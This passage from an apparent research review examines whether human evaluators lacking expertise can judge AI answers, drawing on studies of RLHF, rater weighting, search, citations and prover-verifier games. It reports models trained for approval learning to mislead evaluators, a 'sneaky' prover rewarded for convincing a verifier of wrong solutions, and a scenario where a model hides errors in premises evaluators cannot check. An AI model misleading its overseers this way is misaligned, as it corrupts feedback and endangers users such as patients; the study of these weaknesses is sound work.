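| Change after RLHF | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Code |
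|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | up 6.0 points | up 9.4 points | up 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5 percent on a choice between two answers is worse than chance. The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent and appeared better supported, and their wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' tests. Evaluators put in no less effort after the models were trained. They used their full time on the reading task both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's code.

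Missing background knowledge probably doesn't explain the reading results, because the story contained the answer. Evaluators had three minutes per question, and most people would need about fifteen minutes to read the whole story. The code evaluators were experienced Python programmers who had ten minutes per program. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare evaluators of different ability, so the experiment can't separate the effects of too little time from those of too little knowledge.

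*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) raises a more serious objection, based on an inspection of the experiment's code. In the reading task, the reward models never received the story, and the model in training received only its opening, which was too short to settle the right answer in about 86 to 88 percent of cases. The model could not learn to be correct, and the reward models could not have recognised a correct answer, so a persuasive argument was almost the only thing left to reward. In the code task, about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short.

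Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They switched to the newer Llama 3.1, gave both models the full story and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward rose. When they used Llama 3.1 but withheld the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators can't read long articles either. If so, the experiment reasonably simulates feedback from a judge who knows nothing about the matter. It is poor evidence about RLHF in general, where evaluators usually have some relevant information. The human error rates still stand as measurements of how people judged those particular outputs, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. They also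 accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

The successful replication used a reward model trained on ordinary users' preferences, so imperfect feedback can teach a model to answer correctly when the reward model can check the answer against a passage. The warfarin question comes with no passage, so the knowledge needed to judge an answer has to come from the raters or from the reward model's earlier training.

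*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports another case in which approval and honesty diverged. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48 percent. On one of the tests, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and two other kinds of misleading language also became more common. Because an unverified claim can still be true, this is stronger evidence for the direction of Wen and colleagues' result than for its size.

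### Weighting raters by estimated expertise

If some raters know more than others, developers could give their ratings more weight. Liu and colleagues describe a way to do this with a single reliability number for each rater, β, which multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater with a high β nearly always chooses the answer with the higher reward, and a rater with a β of zero chooses at random. The fitting procedure estimates the rewards and each rater's β together.

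Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, apply a similar idea to labels, such as "toxic" or "neutral", from raters whose expertise is unknown. If K is the number of possible labels and β_i lies between 0 and 1, they assume that

P(rater i gives label y) = β_i × P(y according to the model) + (1 − β_i) / K

Under REALM, a rater is assumed either to give the label that the model in training would give or to guess evenly among all the labels. The model and the β values improve together, without anyone supplying correct answers. On three sets of real crowdsourced labels, REALM beat the best alternative, including majority vote, by 2.9 points on average. Ghiasvand and colleagues had kept only the most and least accurate raters in each set, which gives a method like this more to gain.

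REALM can work even when reliable raters are in the minority. In some simulations, one rater gave the correct label 90 percent of the time and the other two only 10 percent. Random labels follow no rule, so the model learns the pattern in the good rater's labels and gives the others less weight. But if most raters share an error, such as favouring assured answers, the model can easily learn that pattern instead, and the method will probably rate those people as reliable and the dissenting experts as noise. Ghiasvand and colleagues did simulate systematic errors, but each rater had their own, so the model had no common error to learn.

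Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, show exactly why this is so hard to avoid. Their method, designed for training simulated robots, allows a rater's weight to be negative, in which case it reverses that person's choices. In principle, this could turn the non-experts in the worked example into a useful source. Two explanations fit their choices equally well:

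| | r_A − r_B | Experts' weight | Non-experts' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | +1 | +2.20 | −0.62 |
| B is better | −1 | −2.20 | +0.62 |

In both rows, experts would choose A 90 percent of the time and non-experts 35 percent, so more data of the same kind cannot show which row is correct. Hosseini and colleagues' method chooses between them by assuming that most raters are reliable. When that was true in their simulations, the method found the right direction about 99 percent of the time. If 10 percent of raters were experts, the same assumption would cause the method to reverse the experts' choices.

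Reversing all of a non-expert's choices would also make the many correct ones wrong. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that let a rater's reliability vary by type of question, but these need enough ratings from each person on each type. *PEBS* (2026) handles sparse data with shrinkage, which pulls uncertain estimates for individual raters towards the group. This is sensible when the group is mostly right, but if the group is mostly wrong, it could erase a lone expert's difference from it.

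### Letting raters decline

Raters could also skip what they can't judge. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), the annotators who checked the data could mark an item "unfamiliar" if they lacked the expertise. They did this for 16 of 110 items in one check on answers to difficult questions, mostly about software and mathematics.

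In the worked example of 10 experts and 90 non-experts, the reward would favour A only if at least 64 non-experts declined to judge, assuming those who remained were no better informed than those who left. Fewer would be enough if the worst-informed were the most likely to decline. But a non-expert who finds the warfarin answer coherent has little reason to skip it.

Payment can further discourage evaluators from admitting they don't know. Wen and colleagues paid their code evaluators $9 for a correct verdict with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one with full confidence and $2 for "unsure". Someone with no idea would earn $5 on average by guessing with full confidence. The researchers chose these rates to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as probabilities. A company that wants evaluators to say when they don't know has to pay at least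 as much for "unsure" as they would earn on average by guessing.

Developers might try to infer uncertainty from behaviour instead, such as how long a rater takes. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested response time on comparisons by 227 crowdworkers and found it was not a useful signal of how strongly they preferred an answer. The crowdworkers also had to give reasons and other ratings, which may have hidden any relationship.

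### Sending items to experts

Routing puts the scarce experts where they are most needed, but they are expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of reward models, the researchers offered $250 an hour for experts in 30 subjects and still struggled to recruit people who could judge the harder items and to get them to agree. At that rate, an hour of one expert's time on each of 40,000 comparisons, about the size of NVIDIA's dataset, would cost $10 million, which a leading AI company could afford but most academic groups could not.

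A cheaper option is to ask the person who posed the question. *Users as Annotators* argues that users know more about the subjects of their own questions than hired annotators do. It proposes to measure each user's attentiveness by secretly pairing a stronger model with a weaker one and counting how often the user prefers the stronger, which avoids relying on the majority's opinion. Asking users works best with people like programmers, who can run the code they asked for. A patient asks about warfarin because they don't know the answer, and could pass the attentiveness test while still preferring a wrong answer.

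When experts can review only some of the items, a common approach is to send them those on which the raters disagree or the reward model is uncertain. This can miss errors that the raters share. If only 5 percent of non-experts chose A, three of them would all choose B 86 percent of the time. A reward model trained on their choices would also be confident in B, so in those cases the item would never reach an expert.

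Experts therefore need to check a random sample of items, including ones that nobody has questioned. If a shared error affects 5 percent of items, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of them. Checking 60 items by hand doesn't correct the rest of the data, but it can show that most raters are wrong on a type of question, which the weighting methods can't detect from the raters' choices alone.

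## Can evaluators make up for missing knowledge by searching or by questioning the model?

Experts are scarce and expensive, so developers often let other evaluators look things up or ask an AI model for help. This works well for a single fact that evaluators can check in a reliable source. On harder questions, people with a search engine or a chatbot do better than they would by guessing on their own. But in the two largest experiments described below, they did no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave.

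### Questions that a web search does not answer

Rein and colleagues (2023) built GPQA, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, to be "Google-proof". Domain experts wrote the questions to require understanding, not just recall of facts. Other experts in the same field then tried them, as did skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access. *USA* (2026), a paper that uses the questions to test AI agents, describes these non-experts as holding PhDs in other sciences.

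The non-experts spent over half an hour on each question on average and got 34 percent right, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). The experts got 65 percent, or 74 percent after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised later. Guessing evenly among the four options would get 25 percent. If people guess this way whenever they don't know an answer, the non-experts worked out the answers to about 12 percent of the questions and the experts about 53 percent.

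One question, reproduced in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell them apart. Anyone who knows that a short-lived state has a less definite energy can look up the formula and finish in a few minutes. But the question doesn't mention the uncertainty principle, so a biologist who searches for "energy levels" and "lifetime" may find accurate physics without recognising the relation needed to answer it.

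GPQA therefore shows that capable people can search for a long time and still not make up for missing knowledge. It doesn't show how often searching fails on ordinary questions, because Rein and colleagues designed its questions to be hard to answer by searching. The selection is even stricter in Diamond, the 198-question subset on which developers usually test models. Diamond contains only questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did, so the non-experts could not score above a third on it. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65 and 34 percent as the expert and non-expert scores on Diamond, but those figures are for the wider set.

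Models have since overtaken the people. GPT-4 scored 39 percent on Diamond when GPQA came out, and Artificial Analysis now lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated". A non-expert checking a leading model on such questions would now be right far more often by accepting every answer than by trusting their own research. But they would then miss all the wrong answers, which evaluators are there to find.

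### Asking the model about its own answer

Evaluators can also question the model. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, using sandwiching, a method proposed by Ajeya Cotra. Researchers choose a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts then try to get good answers out of the model, and the researchers use expert knowledge only to score the results.

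One group answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, which covers subjects such as law and sociology. These people were limited mainly by what they knew. Another group was limited mainly by time, because they had five minutes to answer each question about a text of around 5,000 words. Each person answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot much weaker than today's, and another 100 with no outside help.

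| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Long texts, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model, asked directly | 57 | 59 |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90 | 94 |

People using the model did better than either the model alone or people alone. Participants wrote in their notes that they learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Some asked it for definitions before showing it the question, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Others cleared the conversation and asked about each option separately, to see whether the replies contradicted one another. Those working with a long text asked the model for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

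Bowman and colleagues had five people in each of two groups but dropped the best performer from each, because the method requires people who lack the knowledge or skill and these two scored 84 and 89 percent unaided. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which evaluators of new AI output would not have. This should help participants learn when to trust the chatbot, but their accuracy was only 0.7 points higher in the second half of the work. On the exam questions, access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54 to 80 percent, taking them from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident.

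Looking for contradictions in a model's answers doesn't expose a mistake the model makes every time. One participant was asked which style of leadership got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by Lewin, Lippitt and White. The participant asked a chatbot about the experiment, then cleared the conversation and asked about two of the styles separately. The chatbot's answers favoured democratic or "participative" leadership each time, and the participant chose democratic, but the correct answer was authoritarian.

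### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these conversations and doubted that cross-examination explained the gains. On the exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, while those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. The gap was larger in a replication (3.6 versus 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest.

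The message counts are weak evidence for this, because a hard question can cause both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. But a rough calculation shows the strategy could produce the result. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among four options. Their unaided score of 57 percent then means they knew about 43 percent of the answers. If they took the model's answer on the other 57 percent of questions, and the model was right on 57 percent of those, they would score about 76 percent, close to their actual score of 75 percent.

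The model was probably less accurate on the questions people couldn't answer, so participants may also have done some useful checking. For the long texts, the same calculation gives 72 percent, below the actual 77, and Recchia and colleagues found no relation between the number of messages and accuracy on these texts. Those participants could check what the chatbot told them against the text in front of them.

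The strategy works only if people know things that the model doesn't. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the people in this calculation would raise accuracy by about two percentage points, provided they never overruled a correct answer.

### Law, medicine and an invented language

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments using topics that few participants would know. In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions each, one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. The model's answers, recorded beforehand, were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

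Participants first gave a probability for each answer, then chatted with the model and gave their probabilities again. The instructions recommended the techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found helpful. Half the participants also read an argument for each option, written by the model. (Recchia and colleagues name GPT-3.5 as the chat model when they describe their method, but mention GPT-4 when they introduce the experiment.)

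People's accuracy rose from about 55 percent before they chatted with the model to 71 percent afterwards, still significantly below the model's 75 percent. Chatting typically multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. So they could tell good answers from bad to some extent, but they usually moved towards the wrong answers too.

Participants reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's recorded answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations. In 20, the model had supported the correct answer during the chat. Another 12 had other explanations, such as participants who seemed to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, participants had exposed contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies, so questioning the model worked in about a fifth of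 the 192 cases.

People who read arguments for both options were more accurate when the model was wrong. This result is encouraging for debates between AIs, which work on a similar principle, but it comes from an exploratory analysis. Over all questions, they scored 73 percent and the others scored 69 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their final probabilities were somewhat less accurate, probably because confidently deferring to a model works well when it is right three times out of four.

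### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in Study 1 spent about seven minutes on a question and had no outside sources, so Study 2 gave people more time and access to the web. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they first read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes without AI tools. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

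The freelancers who received these research questions got 73 percent of their answers right, and the others got 74 percent. GPT-4 was right 75 percent of the time. After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. This happened even among the 39 people in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. They suspect that participants became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. This is an easy mistake because a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements.

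Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored only 50 and 58. The group was tiny, and Recchia and colleagues did not assign people to it at random. Still, the spread in scores raises the possibility that seeing an AI's answer first helps people who are poor at research but hinders those who are good at it.

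Neither study isolates the effect of background knowledge. In Study 2, professional experience in medicine or law made no significant difference, but very few participants had such experience, and the analysis pooled questions from all subjects. A surgeon's advantage on surgical questions could easily go undetected among questions on contracts and Lojban. Effort may also have mattered, since few people in the second wave took more than 20 minutes, although they could have.

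### Tools that help annotators

Evidence from labelling training data is more favourable. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had a small team compare pairs of answers. Annotators had to use a search engine for tasks that involved fact-checking and a language model to run any code that needed testing. They could also consult AI assistants such as GPT-4o, but they made the final judgement themselves.

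To test how much this helped, the researchers had the same annotators label three batches of pairs, each under different conditions. They trained a reward model on each batch and averaged its scores on several benchmarks. The model they started from scored 71.0.

| What annotators had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The same, with AI-written notes on the task and how to judge it | 72.1 | +1.1 |
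| The full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Even without this help, the three batches produced reward models whose scores differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain of 3.2 points is much larger, but differences between the batches could account for most of the 0.7-point gap between the first two rows. These scores also measure the reward model, not the accuracy of the annotators. The full procedure combined web search with AI assistance, so the result doesn't show which of them helped.

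Some of the gain may come from deference to the AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that non-experts can't easily judge some pairs, and they consider AI models with tools the only practical way to label these without paying for experts. In a separate check on objective questions, people without AI tools matched the existing labels 81 percent of the time, and people working with AI matched them 87 percent. But annotators had used AI tools to make the existing labels, which gives the second group an advantage.

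The different results make sense given the tasks. Recchia and colleagues had their law and medical questions rewritten so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into a search engine. Most of the objective pairs in the Skywork data involved mathematics, code, general knowledge or looking for information, and annotators needed at most five minutes per pair. They could probably judge many of these pairs by looking up a fact or running a program.

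### What a search draws on

An evaluator who lacks the background knowledge may not know what to search for. With the warfarin answer, a search for the stated reason, about vitamin K, only confirms that reason. A search for "ibuprofen with warfarin" tests the advice itself and immediately reveals the danger.

An evaluator who searches must still decide which results to trust and whether they apply. They might read on one page that paracetamol is safe with warfarin, and on another that it increases the risk of bleeding. Both can be right, if the first is about an occasional dose and the second about several days of regular use. An evaluator who doesn't know that the length of use matters may believe whichever page looks more official.

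Evaluators may find it even harder to know what would count against a claim. Suppose a model answers that an American court would exclude a witness's account of what a bystander shouted during a car crash, because it is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. A non-expert who searches for "hearsay" will correctly learn that courts generally exclude such statements, and will have no obvious reason to keep looking. A lawyer would think of the exception for excited utterances, statements made under the stress of a startling event, and would check whether it applied.

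An AI model could suggest what to look for. GPT-4 wrote research questions for this purpose in Study 2, but experts thought only about 40 percent of them were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. A current model would probably write better ones. The evaluator would still have to judge which were worth pursuing, and a model that has overlooked an exception may also fail to suggest checking for it.

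This account of why searches fail is partly an inference, since neither of Recchia and colleagues' studies isolates the effect of background knowledge. It does fit the fact that searching works well when the text already supplies the right search terms and one reliable source can settle the question. For example, one of the Lojban questions asked whether *klaku* or *krixa* was the better word for crying at a funeral. A participant searched for both and found a dictionary entry that defines *krixa* as crying out or yelling, which points to *klaku*. Evaluators can check many dates, definitions and quotations in the same way.

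## Do explanations and citations help people judge better, or only persuade them?

AI models usually give reasons for their answers, and many now cite sources, so evaluators often have something to check before searching. Experiments have found that reasons and citations can help evaluators tell right answers from wrong ones, but can also make both easier to believe. The effect seems to depend largely on whether evaluators can check the reasons, which often takes knowledge of the subject.

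### The acceptance ratio

An explanation improves judgement only if it leads people to accept right answers more readily than wrong ones. A simple test is to divide one acceptance rate by the other, with and without the explanation:

acceptance ratio = (share of right answers accepted) / (share of wrong answers accepted)

The denominator is the false acceptance rate. The odds that an accepted answer is right equal this ratio times the odds that a randomly chosen answer is right. If the ratio is 1, an accepted answer is no more likely to be right than a randomly chosen one.

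When most of an AI's answers are right, explanations can raise evaluators' accuracy just by persuading them to accept more answers. Suppose nine in ten answers are right, and evaluators who see answers without explanations accept 60 percent of the right ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. With explanations, they accept 90 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. The share of correct verdicts rises from 61 to 85 percent, but the share of accepted answers that are wrong also rises, from 5.3 to 6.9 percent. Anyone who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had helped, and would miss that accepted answers had become less reliable.

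The ratio of the two acceptance rates can also mislead. An evaluator who accepts 4 percent of right answers and 1 percent of wrong ones has a ratio of 4 but is nearly useless, so readers need both rates as well as the ratio.

### Citations shown to 46 physicians

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a dermatology study, provides counts for a ratio of this kind. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering a question alone, the physician saw the answer from CORA, an AI system that searches guidelines and a textbook, with up to five passages that it cited. The physician marked whether each passage supported CORA's answer, then kept or changed the original answer.

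Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent after they saw CORA's cited answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The published counts imply that CORA was right in about 88 percent of the 736 decisions, so physicians would have done better by adopting all of its answers. No physicians saw CORA's answers without citations or reconsidered a question without CORA's help, so the study can't show how much of the gain came from the citations.

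Chanda and colleagues then looked at decisions where the physician and CORA had disagreed and one of them was right. The last column of the table is the first rate divided by the second.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right | Gave up a correct answer when CORA was wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 1.2 |
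| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 4.3 |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 1.8 |

Physicians' resistance to wrong advice was 92 percent when they saw no support for it and 35 percent when they saw some. However, the study doesn't establish that a supporting citation makes physicians nearly unable to tell good advice from bad.

Each physician judged "support" for themselves after seeing CORA's answer. The researchers did not assign good citations to some answers and poor ones to others. They told physicians to judge support separately from whether the answer was right, but a physician who had started to believe the answer may still have read the passages more generously. So to some extent, the figures show only that physicians who found the evidence convincing changed their minds.

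The two rates also cover different cases, since the first is for physicians who had answered the question incorrectly and the second is for physicians who had answered correctly and so had a reason to resist the advice. A non-expert evaluator is more like the first group and would probably accept wrong advice more often than the table suggests. The figures for wrong advice are also very imprecise. The 35 percent is based on only 23 cases, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 17 to 53 percent.

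The counts are more informative about how well physicians recognise support. Physicians saw support for 121 of the 171 right answers in the table (71 percent) and 23 of the 48 wrong ones (48 percent), a ratio of about 1.5, so perceived support was a useful but weak sign that an answer was right. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably distinguish passages that prove the answer from passages that are merely about the right disease or drug.

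Other experiments summarised by Chanda and colleagues offer better evidence of persuasion. Ding and colleagues found in 2025 that citations raised people's stated trust in AI answers even when the citations were chosen at random. In a 2024 study by Prinster and colleagues, heatmaps on chest X-rays made radiologists quicker to defer to an AI's diagnosis, whether or not it was correct. Learning about AI in general may not protect people from bad advice. Qazi and colleagues reported in 2026 that flawed AI suggestions lowered the accuracy of physicians trained in AI literacy.

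### Fuller text for readers who know less

There is also a good argument that explanations can help readers understand a text. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?* (McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues, 1996), junior high school students read versions of a biology text that differed in cohesion, which is how explicitly a text connects its sentences and paragraphs. Students who knew little about the subject did better with the cohesive version. Those who knew more understood the material more deeply when they read the least cohesive one, apparently because they had to work out the connections themselves.

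This fits Kintsch's account of reading, in which background knowledge fills the gaps that a text leaves. An AI model can fill many of those gaps for a non-expert, for instance by explaining why the warfarin answer mentions green vegetables. But a more cohesive version of that answer would still wrongly recommend ibuprofen. Cohesion helps readers build a situation model of what the text describes, and it helps equally whether the description is true or false.

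### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write explanations in which errors are easier to find. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues call this property legibility in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). In their method, a large model, the prover, solves grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, estimates whether each solution is right.

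Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. The verifier first learns to separate right solutions from wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover is then rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. In the next round, the verifier also learns from the new sneaky solutions, so tricks that worked before tend to stop working. Ideally, the verifier would end up accepting every solution from the helpful prover and no wrong solution from any similar prover, making the acceptance ratio infinite.

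Kirchner and colleagues then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to get the right answer, people judged its solutions less accurately and more slowly than the starting model's. After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the prover now solved many more problems. Persuasion alone can't explain this result, because each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, and accepting everything would have scored only 50 percent.

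The participants could presumably all do grade-school maths, so they were limited by time rather than knowledge. The instructions also forbade calculators and scratch paper. The wrong solutions in the main test came from the helpful prover, which was not trained to deceive. In a pilot, ten people found the sneaky prover's solutions harder to judge in later training rounds, but they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

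The verifier's ability mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had been trained with about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover, but failed when it had been trained with a ten-thousandth. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poor settings as the cause, but they suspect that some verifiers are too weak to check a solution however the prover writes it. The same may be true of people who lack the necessary background.

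Training for legibility also reduced accuracy. The helpful prover got about 60 percent of answers right, compared with 80 percent for the prover trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026). Their paper, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, proposes using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. On a maths test with small models, their solver scored 57.0 percent and the rewritten solutions 56.9, while their version of the original game scored 22.3. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

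Other recent work has used AI models instead of human readers to measure legibility. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and checked whether they could finish the problem. Across 12 reasoning models, the more accurate ones tended to produce slightly less useful reasoning (a correlation of −0.39), with clear exceptions. The most accurate model ranked eleventh for usefulness, but one of the next most accurate ranked first. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) found that training for correctness alone lowered legibility, as scored by an AI judge, by about two points. These results are only a rough guide to what people can check, because a weak model and a non-expert may get stuck in different places.

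### Easy to read, easy to believe

Readers can mistake following an explanation for being able to judge it. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* describes an experiment by Scharrer and colleagues in which non-experts read arguments for claims about the causes of medical problems. Some versions used many technical terms, and others made the same points in familiar words. Readers of the easy versions agreed more with the claims, felt more confident in their own judgement and had less desire to consult an expert, even though judging the claims reliably took the same expertise with either version. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* calls this the easiness effect and lists several studies with similar results.

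Scharrer and colleagues varied the wording of claims but not their truth, so their comparison provides no acceptance ratio. Anyone can put a false claim in plain words as easily as a true one, so plain wording probably raises acceptance of both. Readers' weaker desire to consult an expert could do more damage to human feedback, because an evaluator who would have skipped a difficult answer may feel able to rate it when it is plainly worded.

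AI models are good at producing text that seems clear. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) reports a pilot study of passages from language technology papers, some of them polished by an older OpenAI model. The 20 specialists in the field who took part rated the polished passages as more understandable overall, even though AI-edited text tended to contain longer and more complex words. *Between Knowledge and Care* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fluency illusion", in which polished language gives medical answers more authority than their content deserves. This is based on a small study of 21 diabetes patients and seven specialists, which did not measure the size of the effect. The specialists rated the AI models well on factual explanations but poorly on reasoning about medication, the kind of reasoning that goes wrong in the warfarin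 answer.

Explanations of how something works may be especially deceptive. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts how Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. After writing step-by-step explanations of four of them, the participants rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

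*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests one possible reason, which is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts produce the result. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests another, which is that people may feel they know whatever a search engine or an AI could easily tell them.

An evaluator who has just read how warfarin blocks the recycling of vitamin K may similarly feel that they understand bleeding. Asking them to write down how ibuprofen affects a stomach ulcer might show them that they don't. That could make them less confident, which is useful if they can pass the answer to someone else, but it would not teach them that ibuprofen also affects platelets.

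### Longer explanations and honest uncertainty

The length of an explanation has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with an AI model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects. The models answered 50 to 63 percent of the questions correctly, and people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate.

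Steyvers and colleagues also varied how certain the explanations sounded. Every model assigns probabilities to possible answers, but users normally don't see these probabilities. When the wording matched them, so that an explanation sounded unsure if the model had given its answer a low probability, people's confidence became more realistic. They also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is the improvement the acceptance ratio is meant to detect.

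People did not need to know more to benefit from this wording, because it conveyed the model's own estimate. It therefore can't protect them from errors the model makes confidently. The researchers also chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence. The wording would convey much less on a set where the model is nearly always confident.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

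Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) argue that an explanation helps someone make a decision to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer, whether or not it shows how the AI reached that answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. A person who doubts an AI's claim that there is a way through would have to solve the maze to check it, but if the AI draws the path, the person only has to see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the claim but not refute it, since another path may exist. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the AI's chosen exit doesn't show whether another is nearer. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

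The same kind of explanation can be useful for one question and useless for another. If an AI says Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence that states this in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer at a glance. But if it wrongly calls a film review positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the reader has to read the whole review to discover that the critic hated the film.

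Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier experiments and asked whether people with AI explanations did better than both people alone and the AI alone. They did in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. One of these was Bowman and colleagues' experiment with long texts, where participants could check the chatbot's quotations. In 21 of the other 24 cases, people with explanations did not do better than both. In the remaining three they did, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known.

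Fok and Weld acknowledge that verification still takes knowledge. Even in the maze example, the reader must know that a path can't cross a wall. They also cite psychological research on groups, which found that people who can't solve a problem can be convinced by a demonstration of the correct solution only if they know enough to recognise that it's correct.

Suppose that each explanation has six premises, and that a wrong answer has exactly one false premise, which is equally likely to be any of the six. An evaluator who can check four of the premises, and who accepts every answer in which they find no fault, will accept all the right answers and a third of the wrong ones. They are therefore three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one. An evaluator who can't check any of the premises will accept every answer, right or wrong, however detailed the explanation. If training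 rewards the model for approval, the model may learn to put its errors in the two premises that the first evaluator can't check, and that evaluator would then accept every wrong answer too.

The warfarin answer is even harder to check because it relies on an unstated false premise, that a drug which does not act on vitamin K is safe to take with warfarin. The explanation makes only the correct part of the answer easier to check.

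A citation could solve this problem if it addressed the recommendation. A patient leaflet that warns against taking ibuprofen with warfarin would let almost anyone reject the answer. A textbook passage on how warfarin works would be accurate and relevant, so it would look like support even though it didn't address the recommendation. A citation is therefore most useful to a non-expert when a source they have reason to trust states the conclusion directly.

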